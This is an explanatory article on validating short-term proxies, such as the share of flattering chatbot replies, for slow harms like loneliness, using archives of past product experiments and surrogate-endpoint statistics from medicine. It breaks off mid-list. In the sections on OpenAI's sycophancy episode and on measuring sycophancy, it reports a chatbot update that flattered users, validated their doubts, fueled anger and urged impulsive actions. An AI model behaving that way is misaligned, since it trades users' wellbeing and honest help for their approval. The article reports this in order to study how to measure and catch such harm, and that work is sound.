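# Using past product experiments to validate short-term proxies for slow harms of AI systems

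## Product experiments, proxies and slow harms

In a product experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the current version of a product and others a changed version, then compares the two groups. Technology companies use these tests to decide which changes to launch. Most tests end long before the outcomes companies care about most appear, so companies judge a change by a proxy, a measure that is available within days or weeks and stands in for a slower outcome. Statisticians can use the records companies have built up from past experiments to check whether the changes that moved a proxy also moved the outcome.

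Makers of AI chatbots have a similar problem with safety. They can count flattering replies in an afternoon, but they need months to find out whether those replies leave people lonelier, more dependent or less skilled. One natural approach is to apply the method that companies already use for business outcomes to these harms.

### How a product experiment works

Suppose a chatbot maker wants to know whether a warmer tone affects loneliness. It can assign the tone to some users at random and compare them with the rest. The two groups will be alike on average in age, mood, hours of use and even traits the company didn't record, so any later difference in loneliness beyond what chance produces comes from the tone. Letting users choose the tone and comparing those who switch it on with those who don't could mislead, because people who want a warmer chatbot may be lonelier to begin with. Drug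 trials use the same logic, and *Subset Selection for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2025) describes A/B tests as the digital equivalent of randomized controlled trials.

The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome that the change causes. Nobody observes it directly, so the company estimates it with the gap between the two group averages. This estimate contains noise because people are assigned to the groups at random.

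Loneliness is a good example because researchers have a standard survey for it. People rate eight statements from 1 to 4, including "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out" (*Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, 2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues gave this survey to 981 people and found an average score of 2.22, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.77 (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The SD describes how widely scores spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. An effect of 0.1 SD here is about 0.08 points, roughly what would result if six in ten users raised one of their eight answers by one step. In a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants lowered loneliness by about 0.10 SD (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

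The standard error describes the size of the noise in an estimate. If the company could rerun the same experiment many times, with fresh users and a fresh draw each time, the estimates would scatter around the true effect, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter. With n users in each group, and the outcome in SD units, it is approximately

standard error = √(2 / n)

The standard error is 0.045 SD with 1,000 users in each group, 0.014 SD with 10,000, and 0.0045 SD with 100,000. It shrinks because chance events in users' lives, such as a new job, a bereavement or a bad week, affect the average, and more of these effects cancel out in a larger group. But halving the standard error takes four times as many users.

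Suppose the group with the warmer tone ends up 0.05 SD lonelier than the other group. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of that estimate. With 1,000 users in each group, it runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so the tone might have had no effect or even reduced loneliness. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from 0.02 to 0.08, which is good evidence of some harm.

Adding users is the simplest way to reduce noise, but a company's experiments have to share the same users. A larger sample also doesn't correct a measure that is wrong in a consistent direction. If a survey misses the kind of loneliness that the warmer tone causes, surveying a million users will produce a precise but wrong estimate.

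### Why companies rely on proxies

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year and Microsoft about 100,000. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and earlier research across 13 organizations, cited in the paper, found that most tests run for two weeks or less. But at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, and Facebook ran one on notifications for over a year. These figures come from company publications and the workshop participants' knowledge, not a census, but the ranges are so wide that the exact numbers matter little.

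Platforms track their main business outcomes by the quarter or the year, and the participants all agreed that typical tests are too short to observe them. The standard problem in Sigerson and colleagues is to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users after six months, from only seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. They add that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change is to the language model or to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the maker gives the model.

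Waiting for long-term results means maintaining two versions of the product and, if the new version is better, withholding it from some users for months. Enrollment adds further delay. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that users usually enter a test on a rolling basis, so on any early decision date the long-term outcome can be measured only for those who joined first. Chatbots are also updated often. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released five major updates to its GPT-4o model within about a year. At that rate, a six-month result for one update would arrive after the company had shipped two more.

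Chatbot makers therefore base decisions on quick measures, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where this went wrong. Before a launch, the company ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, then tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on both tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company wrote in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted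 for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The measures in that A/B test were proxies for whether users would like the product, and they may have predicted that accurately. None was a safety proxy, meaning one that is supposed to predict harm to users. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, though it has since added one. The episode doesn't show whether such a test would predict anything about people's lives, because OpenAI pulled the update within days and nobody used it for as long as six months.

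### Harms that take months to appear

A slow harm is one that appears or grows only after weeks or months of use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the slow effects of chatbots into four groups.

- **Socio-affective** harms concern feelings and relationships. A user comes to rely on the chatbot for comfort and sees less of friends. This happens only under sustained use, because it is a change in social habits.
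- **Cognitive** harms concern skill and judgment. A student who hands every essay plan to the chatbot gradually loses the ability to plan one. The skill fades through lack of practice, so no individual session shows the loss.
- **Epistemic** harms concern beliefs and values. A user's political views drift over hundreds of chats, each of which moves them by an amount too small to notice.
- **Clinical** harms concern mental health. A user with mild depression gets worse, or use of the chatbot becomes compulsive, and the escalation is visible only in the course of events over time.

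The list classifies harms that researchers have reason to look for, but it does not show how common they are. The evidence for them ranges from randomized trials to case reports. Some have precedents in older technology. Mitchell and colleagues mention satellite navigation, which can weaken people's sense of where things are.

In most safety tests of language models, a researcher writes a prompt and a grader checks the model's single reply against a rule. This works when the harm is in the text itself, as with instructions to build a weapon, but it works badly for slow harms. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the usual safety checks, but together the replies may shape the student's decisions and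 create emotional dependence.

For example, if one reply in ten is flattering and a user receives twenty replies a day, that user reads about 360 flattering replies in six months. A grader who looked at any one of them would probably judge it harmless, perhaps correctly.

The timing of warning signs matters as well as their number. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who brings up signs of mental distress ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, while the same number spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate that the user is in growing trouble, although the amount of text is about the same. A check run on one message at a time cannot distinguish the two cases.

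Developers have begun to look at longer stretches of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. This addresses part of the problem, but it doesn't measure how the conversations affect users. As Ibrahim and colleagues argue, finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that the reply influenced anyone's decision; the decision itself has to be measured. Similarly, even a complete count of a chatbot's flattering replies can't be linked to loneliness without data on how lonely its users are.

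### A chatbot maker with 200 past changes

A hypothetical company has made 200 changes to its chatbot over several years and kept records of them all. Some were to the system prompt, some to the training, and some to the features around the model.

For each change, the company estimates the effect on a proxy, the share of the chatbot's replies that are flattering. The chatbot writes the next reply in each of a fixed set of 2,000 conversations, once without the change and once with it. A model grader, which is a second language model, then marks each reply as flattering or not. If the share rises from 10% to 13%, the estimated effect is +3 percentage points. The noise in this estimate comes from the limited number of conversations, and the standard error is about 1 point if the two sets of replies count as independent samples.

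Companies already measure this behavior, which they usually call sycophancy. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, explains it as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI also sampled replies to real users in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The score and the live replies moved in the same direction, which is reassuring about the score, but both measure replies rather than slow harms to users. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was still researching emotional dependency, which it described as particularly hard to measure.

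The invented company has gone further. For each of its 200 changes it drew lots among its users, gave one group the change, and kept another group on the older version for six months. Then both groups filled in the loneliness survey. The outcome is the difference in loneliness in SD units, so that a positive number means the change made people lonelier. With 10,000 respondents in each group, the standard error is 0.014 SD. Three entries from its records might look like this:

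| Change | Effect on share of flattering replies | Effect on loneliness after six months |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt that asks for a warmer tone | +3.0 points | +0.020 SD |
| Memory of earlier conversations | +0.5 points | +0.030 SD |
| Training that penalizes flattery | −4.0 points | −0.005 SD |

These rows are not enough evidence to conclude that warmth and memory are bad for people, or that reducing flattery does little good. Two of the three loneliness effects are within two standard errors of zero, and so is the effect of memory on flattery. Even without any noise, three changes would be too few to separate a general rule from the peculiarities of those changes, but two hundred might be enough. If the true effects on loneliness consistently rise and fall with the true effects on flattery, the company could use a change's effect on flattery to help predict its effect on loneliness.

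The set-up borrows from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* by Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify, which uses the example of a customer-support chatbot with a log of 200 past changes. In that example, the proxy is whether a grader judges the replies correct, and the outcome is whether customers' problems stay solved for seven days. Loneliness after six months is much harder to measure. A support business learns within a week, through its ordinary work, whether customers come back with the same problem, but a company has to ask its users to find out how lonely they are. An archive of 200 six-month experiments, each ending with a survey, is therefore a generous assumption that gives the method a better chance than it would have at most companies.

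Now the company's engineers propose change number 201. By evening they know that it lowers the share of flattering replies by two percentage points. They would like to launch it next week, but its effect on loneliness will take six months to appear. Can they use the past effects on the proxy to predict what this change will do to the outcome?

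## What it means for a proxy to be valid

A colleague might reassure the engineers that flattery predicts loneliness, but that could mean any of three things:

1. Across people, users who receive more flattery are lonelier.
2. Within one experiment, flattery carries the change's whole effect on loneliness.
3. Across experiments, the changes that raised flattery more also raised loneliness more.

The engineers need the claim about experiments because they want to infer a product change's effect on loneliness from its effect on flattery. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim about people, since both describe a correlation between flattery and loneliness, but its data points are product changes rather than users.

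Companies usually check whether the model grader counts flattery correctly by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. Schultzberg treats this as a kind of validity separate from the three.

### Prediction across people

The company could use chat logs and a single survey to test the claim about people. Suppose it finds that users who receive more flattery are lonelier. Flattery might be making them lonely, or lonely people might ask for reassurance more often and get flattered as a result. In the second case, a model that flatters less would leave them as lonely as before.

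Running an experiment doesn't remove this problem. The company can randomize who gets a new version of the chatbot, but not how much flattery each person receives from it. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) make this point about both medical trials and A/B tests in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*. They also warn that a search for the best predictor can select a measure that the treatment doesn't affect. For instance, the number of messages a user sends after midnight might predict loneliness very well but stay the same when the chatbot's tone changes.

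### The Prentice criterion

Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint, and for a long time many of them accepted one if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a measure is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

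Prentice turned this into two requirements that researchers can check. The surrogate must carry some information about the outcome, and among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome must not depend on the treatment. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and T the group a person is in, the second requirement is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

When Prentice's criterion holds, a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged also leaves the outcome unchanged. Prentice deliberately required the surrogate to show only whether the treatment affects the outcome, not how large the effect is.

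One of his examples is tumor shrinkage as a surrogate for survival. If a cancer drug has life-threatening side effects, patients who take it will die more often than other patients whose tumors shrank by the same amount, so the criterion fails. The warmer tone could cause a similar failure. People might enjoy talking to a warmer chatbot more, spend their evenings with it, and see less of their friends. They would then be lonelier than users of the older version who receive the same amount of flattery. This is a direct effect, a part of the change's effect on the outcome that doesn't pass through the proxy.

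The criterion can also fail without any direct effect. Suppose a change affects loneliness only by reducing flattery. Among users who are flattered in one reply out of ten, those on the new version have probably asked for praise more insistently than those on the old one. If people who ask for praise are lonelier to begin with, the two groups will differ in loneliness despite receiving equal flattery. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the general problem and warns that ignoring it leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

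Prentice also held that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it probably wouldn't work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, flattery might be a good proxy for slow harm when testing changes to a chatbot's tone, but a poor one when testing a memory feature.

The company in the example can't apply the criterion to its own proxy, because grading a fixed set of conversations produces a flattery score for each version of the chatbot but not for each user. Schultzberg points out that this is normal for offline tests, which score a model's outputs, while the outcome describes its users. To check the criterion, the company would have to grade the real chats of the people in its experiments.

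### The surrogate index

Economists have used the Prentice criterion to estimate long-term effects when the only experiment is a short one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets. The first comes from the short experiment and contains the proxies but not the outcome. The second contains the proxies and the outcome for a different set of people, but not who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

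1. In the second dataset, fit a model that predicts each person's outcome from their proxies and from background characteristics such as age. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of everyone in the short experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

With a linear model, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each proxy by its coefficient and adding up the results. Suppose a chatbot maker has followed a panel of users for six months. It finds that each extra percentage point of flattery in a person's chats goes with 0.004 SD more loneliness, and each extra ten minutes of daily use with 0.010 SD more. In a two-week experiment, a new change lowers flattery by 2 points and raises daily use by 3 minutes. The predicted effect on loneliness is

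(−2 × 0.004) + (0.3 × 0.010) = −0.005 SD

This is correct only under three assumptions. The groups in the short experiment must not differ systematically before treatment, which random assignment ensures. The proxies must together satisfy the Prentice criterion, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. The relation between the proxies and the outcome must be the same in both datasets, which they call comparability. If the panel contained long-time enthusiasts and the experiment contained new users, comparability would be doubtful. Nobody can test surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets alone, because neither records both treatment and outcome for the same person.

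The surrogate index therefore depends mainly on the claims about people and about single experiments. Its coefficients come from comparing people with one another, and the Prentice criterion justifies using them to predict the effect of a change. The index doesn't need an archive of past experiments.

Using several proxies makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which may predict purchases well if the advertisements are informative. But a clickbait advertisement also gets clicks from people who don't want to buy anything, so an index based only on clicks will overestimate the purchases it leads to. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces this error, because disappointed visitors leave quickly.

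Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program in California with nine years of results from four sites. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to recover them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, where they ignored who had received the training. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to get close to the real long-term effect. For employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller than when using the nine-year results, a reduction that would otherwise require more than twice as many participants.

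That extra precision depends on the surrogacy assumption. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* discusses a similar calculation for breast cancer, in which predictors of death gave almost three times as much information about a treatment's effect on mortality as the deaths themselves. The paper accepts the calculation but argues that the result exposes a flaw in the Prentice criterion. At the least, a small standard error on a surrogate index is not evidence that the surrogate is valid.

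The California test was also a favorable one, because early employment is an early measurement of the outcome itself, whereas flattery isn't an early measurement of loneliness. Sigerson and colleagues call a proxy like early employment an autosurrogate, meaning that a company uses the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. They also found that people at technology companies use "surrogate index" for almost any formula that converts short-run effects into a long-run estimate, so you can't tell from the name alone which assumptions a company is making.

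Athey and colleagues accept that people may doubt surrogacy in any single application. They recommend building a library of studies that records which proxies have matched long-term results in many programs. Such a library would be evidence for the claim about experiments.

### Trial-level validity

Medical statisticians began to study that claim directly in the 1990s. Daniels and Hughes (1997) and Buyse and colleagues (2000) treated each clinical trial as one data point, made up of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Trial-level validity is how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome across trials.

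Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible evaluation of surrogacy in Bayesian adaptive platform studies*, measure this by hiding the outcome results for one group of patients, then predicting the treatment's effect on the outcome in that group from its effect on the surrogate and from the data on the other groups. They repeat this for every group. The surrogate is useful if these predictions are more accurate than predictions that ignore it. The chatbot maker could do the same with its 200 changes.

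The most common summary is the trial-level R-squared. If τS is a change's true effect on the proxy and τY its true effect on the outcome, then across the archive

R² = Cov(τS, τY)² / [Var(τS) × Var(τY)]

The covariance in the numerator is the effect covariance, which describes how the two effects vary together. R² is the share of the variation in true outcome effects that a straight-line prediction from true proxy effects explains. It runs from 0, where the line explains none of the variation, to 1, where it predicts every effect exactly. The company has only noisy estimates of these effects, so it must remove the noise before using the formula.

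A proxy with an R² of 0.5 reduces the typical prediction error by only about 29%. Suppose the true effects on loneliness have a standard deviation of 0.020 SD across the archive. Without the proxy, the company's best guess for a new change is the archive average, with a typical error of 0.020 SD. With an R² of 0.5, the typical error is 0.020 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.014 SD. Even an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 0.006 SD.

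R² also depends on which changes are in the archive. Suppose each extra point of flattery adds 0.005 SD of loneliness, and individual changes scatter around that line by 0.010 SD. If the changes' effects on flattery have a standard deviation of 2 points, R² is 0.5. If the company's changes had been more cautious and the standard deviation were only 1 point, R² would be 0.2, even though flattery is equally harmful in both cases. Schultzberg adds that R² leaves out the direction and scale of the relation, so a company also needs the line to make a decision.

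### Why the Prentice criterion and trial-level validity can come apart

Schultzberg proved that a proxy can satisfy the Prentice criterion in every experiment without having trial-level validity, and vice versa. His proof uses two simple cases, which also apply to flattery and loneliness.

In the first case there are four changes, with effects in arbitrary units:

| Change | Effect on flattery | Loneliness added per unit of flattery | Effect on loneliness |
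|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Changes A and C might lead the chatbot to praise people for staying in, and B and D to praise them for calling a friend. In each experiment, the change affects loneliness only through flattery, and the Prentice criterion holds. But whether a change raises flattery by 1 unit or 2, it is as likely to reduce loneliness as to increase it, so the trial-level R² is zero.

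For the opposite case, suppose a change raises every user's flattery by 2 units and every user's loneliness by 2 units. Among users of the same version, flattery varies with what they happen to talk about and loneliness varies for unrelated reasons, so the two aren't correlated. Users of the new version are therefore still 2 units lonelier on average than users of the old version whose logs show the same amount of flattery, and the Prentice criterion fails. But if the company's other changes raise both measures by 1 unit, or both by 3, a change's effect on flattery perfectly predicts its effect on loneliness, and the trial-level R² is 1.

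One equation covers both cases:

effect on outcome = slope × effect on proxy + direct effect

If the slope is the same for every change and there are no direct effects, a proxy that satisfies the Prentice criterion will also predict effects across experiments. In the first case, the slope differs from change to change. In the second, the slope is zero and the whole effect is direct, but it happens to equal the effect on the proxy.

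This means the company doesn't have to prove that flattery causes loneliness, and it doesn't need a flattery score for each user. But it does need many experiments, because each one supplies only one data point. A new change can also break the pattern. If flattery and loneliness have risen together only because warmer versions of the chatbot increase both, training the model to flatter less without making it less warm will lower the flattery score but leave users just as lonely.

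### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can also point in the wrong direction. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate value improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed.

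In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three reasons a treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome. The treatment may have a harmful direct effect that outweighs the benefit through the surrogate. The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause that makes the surrogate look more beneficial than it is. The treatment may also improve the surrogate mainly in people whose outcomes depend little on it.

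The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose a change lowers flattery by 4 points for 90% of users but raises it by 10 points for the 10% who are socially isolated. Average flattery falls by 2.6 points. If each point of flattery adds 0.001 SD of loneliness for most users and 0.020 SD for isolated ones, average loneliness rises by about 0.016 SD. The company would see the average flattery score improve while its users became lonelier on average, even though flattery makes every user lonelier and the change works only through flattery.

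The best-known medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope they would save lives.

To test this, the trial's investigators first gave patients one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and monitored their hearts (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Of the 2,309 patients recruited, 1,727 (75%) responded with fewer extra beats. The investigators then randomly gave only these patients either a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the main comparison had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

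After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Two-thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped it early too, because of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and little prospect of a long-term benefit.

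Extra heartbeats did predict death across patients, so the claim about people was true. It isn't clear that this was a surrogate paradox in the strict sense, because nobody had shown that suppressing the beats was itself beneficial. A badly damaged heart might both produce extra beats and be more likely to stop. But doctors who relied on the surrogate would have made the same mistake whether or not the case met the strict definition.

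An archive of past trials might have helped them. All three drugs suppressed the extra beats and none showed a survival benefit, so a record of several such trials would have been a warning if they had counted deaths. An archive of trials of other kinds of heart drug could have falsely reassured them.

### How strong the relation has to be

Medical assessors have no single cut-off for accepting a surrogate. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which evaluates treatments for the public health system, proposed one of the most explicit rules in 2011. The rule, for cancer trials, is based on the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome. The institute regards a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and as invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less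 (an R² of 0.49).

Because the rule applies to the lower end of the interval, the estimate has to be higher than the threshold. By a standard approximation, a proxy would need an estimated R² of about 0.88 to pass with an archive of 20 trials, and about 0.78 with 200. Both figures assume that every trial measured its effects without noise.

The US Food and Drug Administration approves some drugs early because of their effect on a surrogate, with mixed results. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) contrasts two cases. The agency approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a study found that the drug also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but Hsiao and colleagues write that later results showed no benefit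 to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

A chatbot maker doesn't need to apply the German rule to every use of a proxy. A proxy too weakly related to the harm to replace six-month experiments could still help the company decide which changes to test in them. But if the company wants to launch change 201 without such an experiment, a standard close to the medical one seems reasonable, because a mistake could expose millions of people to the harm.

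### The argument in five premises

The company would like to conclude that change 201's effect on flattery predicts its effect on loneliness, with a margin of error that it can calculate from the archive. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Past experiments measured the harm. The archive must contain each change's effect on loneliness itself, after enough time for the effect to appear. Data on retention or satisfaction can't substitute for it.

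2. True effects on the harm vary enough for the company to recover them from the noise. If all 200 changes had almost the same effect on loneliness, the differences between the estimates would be mostly chance, and the company would have no relation to learn.

3. Effects that bypass the proxy are absent or unrelated to effects on the proxy. Unrelated direct effects make predictions less precise. Related ones also distort the slope, which then combines the effect of flattery with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it.

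4. The next change belongs to the same class as the past ones, meaning that one relation between proxy effects and outcome effects holds for all of them. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his framework.

5. The relation survives once launches depend on the proxy. When the company starts launching changes because of their flattery scores, it stops collecting six-month results for those changes. Its engineers also gain a reason to look for changes that lower the score, whether or not they make anyone less lonely.

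## Estimating how true effects vary together

Suppose the chatbot maker has six-month loneliness results for all 200 of its past changes. It could plot each change as a dot, with the estimated effect on flattery on the horizontal axis and the estimated effect on loneliness on the vertical axis. If the dots slope upward, flattery looks like a good proxy, and a line fitted through them can be used to predict change 201's effect on loneliness from its effect on flattery.

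But each dot shows a pair of estimates, and the company wants to know about the true effects. Noise moves every dot away from its true position, which can make a strong relation look weak. If the company measured both effects on the same users, noise can also produce a relation where none exists.

### What the plot contains

Each estimated effect is the true effect plus noise. Each experiment assigns the change at random, so the noise is uncorrelated with the true effects. The covariance of the estimates therefore equals the covariance of the true effects plus the covariance of the noise.

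Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give a formula for the second part. Let n be the number of users in an experiment, with n/2 in each group. (The earlier formula for the standard error, √(2/n), counted the users in one group only.) Let C be the covariance between the proxy and the outcome among users of the same version. Averaging over n/2 users divides this covariance by n/2, which leaves 2C/n in each group. The estimated effect is the difference between two groups of different people, so their noise adds up to 4C/n. With hats marking estimates, the expected covariance across the archive is

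Cov(τ̂S, τ̂Y) = Cov(τS, τY) + (4/n) × C

The variances follow the same rule, with the variance among users in place of C. Loneliness in SD units has a variance of 1 among users, so an experiment with 20,000 users has a noise variance of 0.0002. The square root of this is 0.014 SD, the standard error the company had with 10,000 people in each group.

Only larger experiments shrink the noise term; running more of them doesn't. With 2,000 past changes instead of 200, the company would know the sum of the two parts more accurately, but the sum would still include the noise. A company that fits in more experiments by making each one smaller increases the noise term.

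### Independent noise hides a relation

The company's flattery scores come from a fixed set of 2,000 conversations, and its loneliness scores come from a survey of users. The two estimates share no data, so their noise should be unrelated and add nothing to the covariance on average. The noise still inflates both variances, and R² divides by them, so the observed R² is too low.

The reliability ratio measures how bad this is. It is the share of the variation in estimated effects that comes from true effects:

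reliability ratio = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Schultzberg shows that, in a large archive, the observed R² is the true R² multiplied by the reliability ratios of the proxy and the outcome. In his customer-support example, the true effects on the grader's score have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability ratio is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, the two variances are equal, so the ratio is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed R² will be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

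The numbers for flattery and loneliness could easily be similar. In the earlier example, where each point of flattery adds 0.005 SD of loneliness and R² is 0.5, true effects on flattery have a standard deviation of 2 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the reliability ratio for flattery is again 0.8. True effects on loneliness have a variance of 0.0002, the same as the noise variance in a survey of 20,000 people, so the reliability ratio for loneliness is 0.5. The R² in the plot would then be about 0.2.

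The line through the dots is also too flat, because noise in the flattery scores spreads the dots sideways. This multiplies the slope by the proxy's reliability ratio, reducing it from 0.005 to 0.004. Noise in the loneliness scores only spreads the dots up and down, so it doesn't change the slope on average.

These errors would make the company too pessimistic about its proxy. It might drop a useful safety measure or run six-month experiments it could have skipped.

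### Shared noise can create a relation or reverse it

Suppose the company grades the real chats of the people in its experiments for flattery, and surveys the same people about loneliness. In some experiments, chance will put slightly more lonely people in the group that gets the change. If lonely people seek reassurance more often, that group will also receive more flattery, and the estimated effects on flattery and loneliness will both be too high. In other experiments, chance will put more lonely people in the control group, and both estimates will be too low. A plot of one estimate against the other will therefore slope upward even if none of the changes had any effect.

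Companies can see this in their own data. Sigerson and colleagues describe placebo experiments, in which an analyst takes the users from a past experiment and randomly splits them into two new groups, ignoring who got the change. The true effects are now zero, but a plot of the estimated effects from many such experiments will still show a strong relation between any two measures that go together among users. Making the experiments larger pulls the estimates closer to zero but leaves their correlation the same, because the variances and the covariance shrink together.

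Shared noise can even reverse the sign of the estimated relationship. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Users who click more also tend to buy more, so the noise in the two measures is positively correlated. But making headlines more like clickbait raises clicks and can lower purchases, so the true effects are negatively correlated. If the experiments are small enough, the noise outweighs the true effects and the plot of estimated effects slopes upward.

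One can write the expected slope through the estimated effects as a weighted average. If κ is the proxy's reliability ratio and all experiments are the same size, then

observed slope = κ × slope across experiments + (1 − κ) × slope across users

With small experiments, κ is close to zero and the plot mostly shows the relation across people. The company's 200 randomized experiments would then tell it roughly what a single survey of its users could have, and it still wouldn't know whether flattery makes people lonely or lonely people seek flattery.

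*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the size of the problem with 1,500 simulated experiments. The true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7. The estimated effects then have an expected correlation of about 0.53, so a proxy with a true R² of 0.04 appears to have an R² of 0.28. The paper describes this example as exaggerated, but in its real data, from a recommendation system, many proxies had noise that correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

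Here, a correction that assumes independent noise raises an R² that is already too high. Schultzberg tried this in simulations with a true R² of 0.60. When the noise in the two measures had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate averaged 0.86, and at 0.5 it averaged 0.98. He warns that any company that grades the same sessions its experiment measures has this problem. The chatbot maker's fixed set of conversations avoids it, though that set may be less like users' real conversations.

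### Four ways to remove the noise

Bibaut and colleagues adapt three methods from economics, where researchers have long had to combine many experiments that each shift the cause of interest only slightly. The simplest is to subtract the noise:

1. Calculate the variances and the covariance of the estimated effects across the archive.
2. Calculate the variances and the covariance of the two measures among users of the same version.
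3. Multiply the results of step 2 by 4/n and subtract them from the results of step 1.
4. Divide the corrected covariance by the corrected variance of the proxy effects to get the slope, or put all three corrected numbers into the formula for R².

Step 2 can draw on the whole user base, so it is usually very precise. But the method assumes that the two measures vary among users in the same way in every experiment. This might be wrong if, say, some experiments covered teenagers and others covered paying business customers.

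The jackknife doesn't need that assumption:

1. Multiply each user's measurements by 2 if the user got the change and by −2 otherwise. The average of these values over all n users is the estimated effect.
2. Take one user's value for the proxy and multiply it by the effect on the outcome estimated from everyone else in the experiment.
3. Repeat this for every user and average the products, first within each experiment and then across experiments.
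4. Subtract the product of the two average effects across the archive. The result is the effect covariance.

The estimated effects on flattery and loneliness share noise because both use data from the same people. Leaving a person out of one estimate removes the noise they would add to both. The same procedure with flattery, the proxy, in place of loneliness gives the variance of the proxy's true effects. However, the company has to process individual records from every experiment, which can be expensive with millions of users.

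The third method has the forbidding name of limited-information maximum likelihood, but it is easy to picture:

1. Rescale the plot so that the noise has the same spread in every direction.
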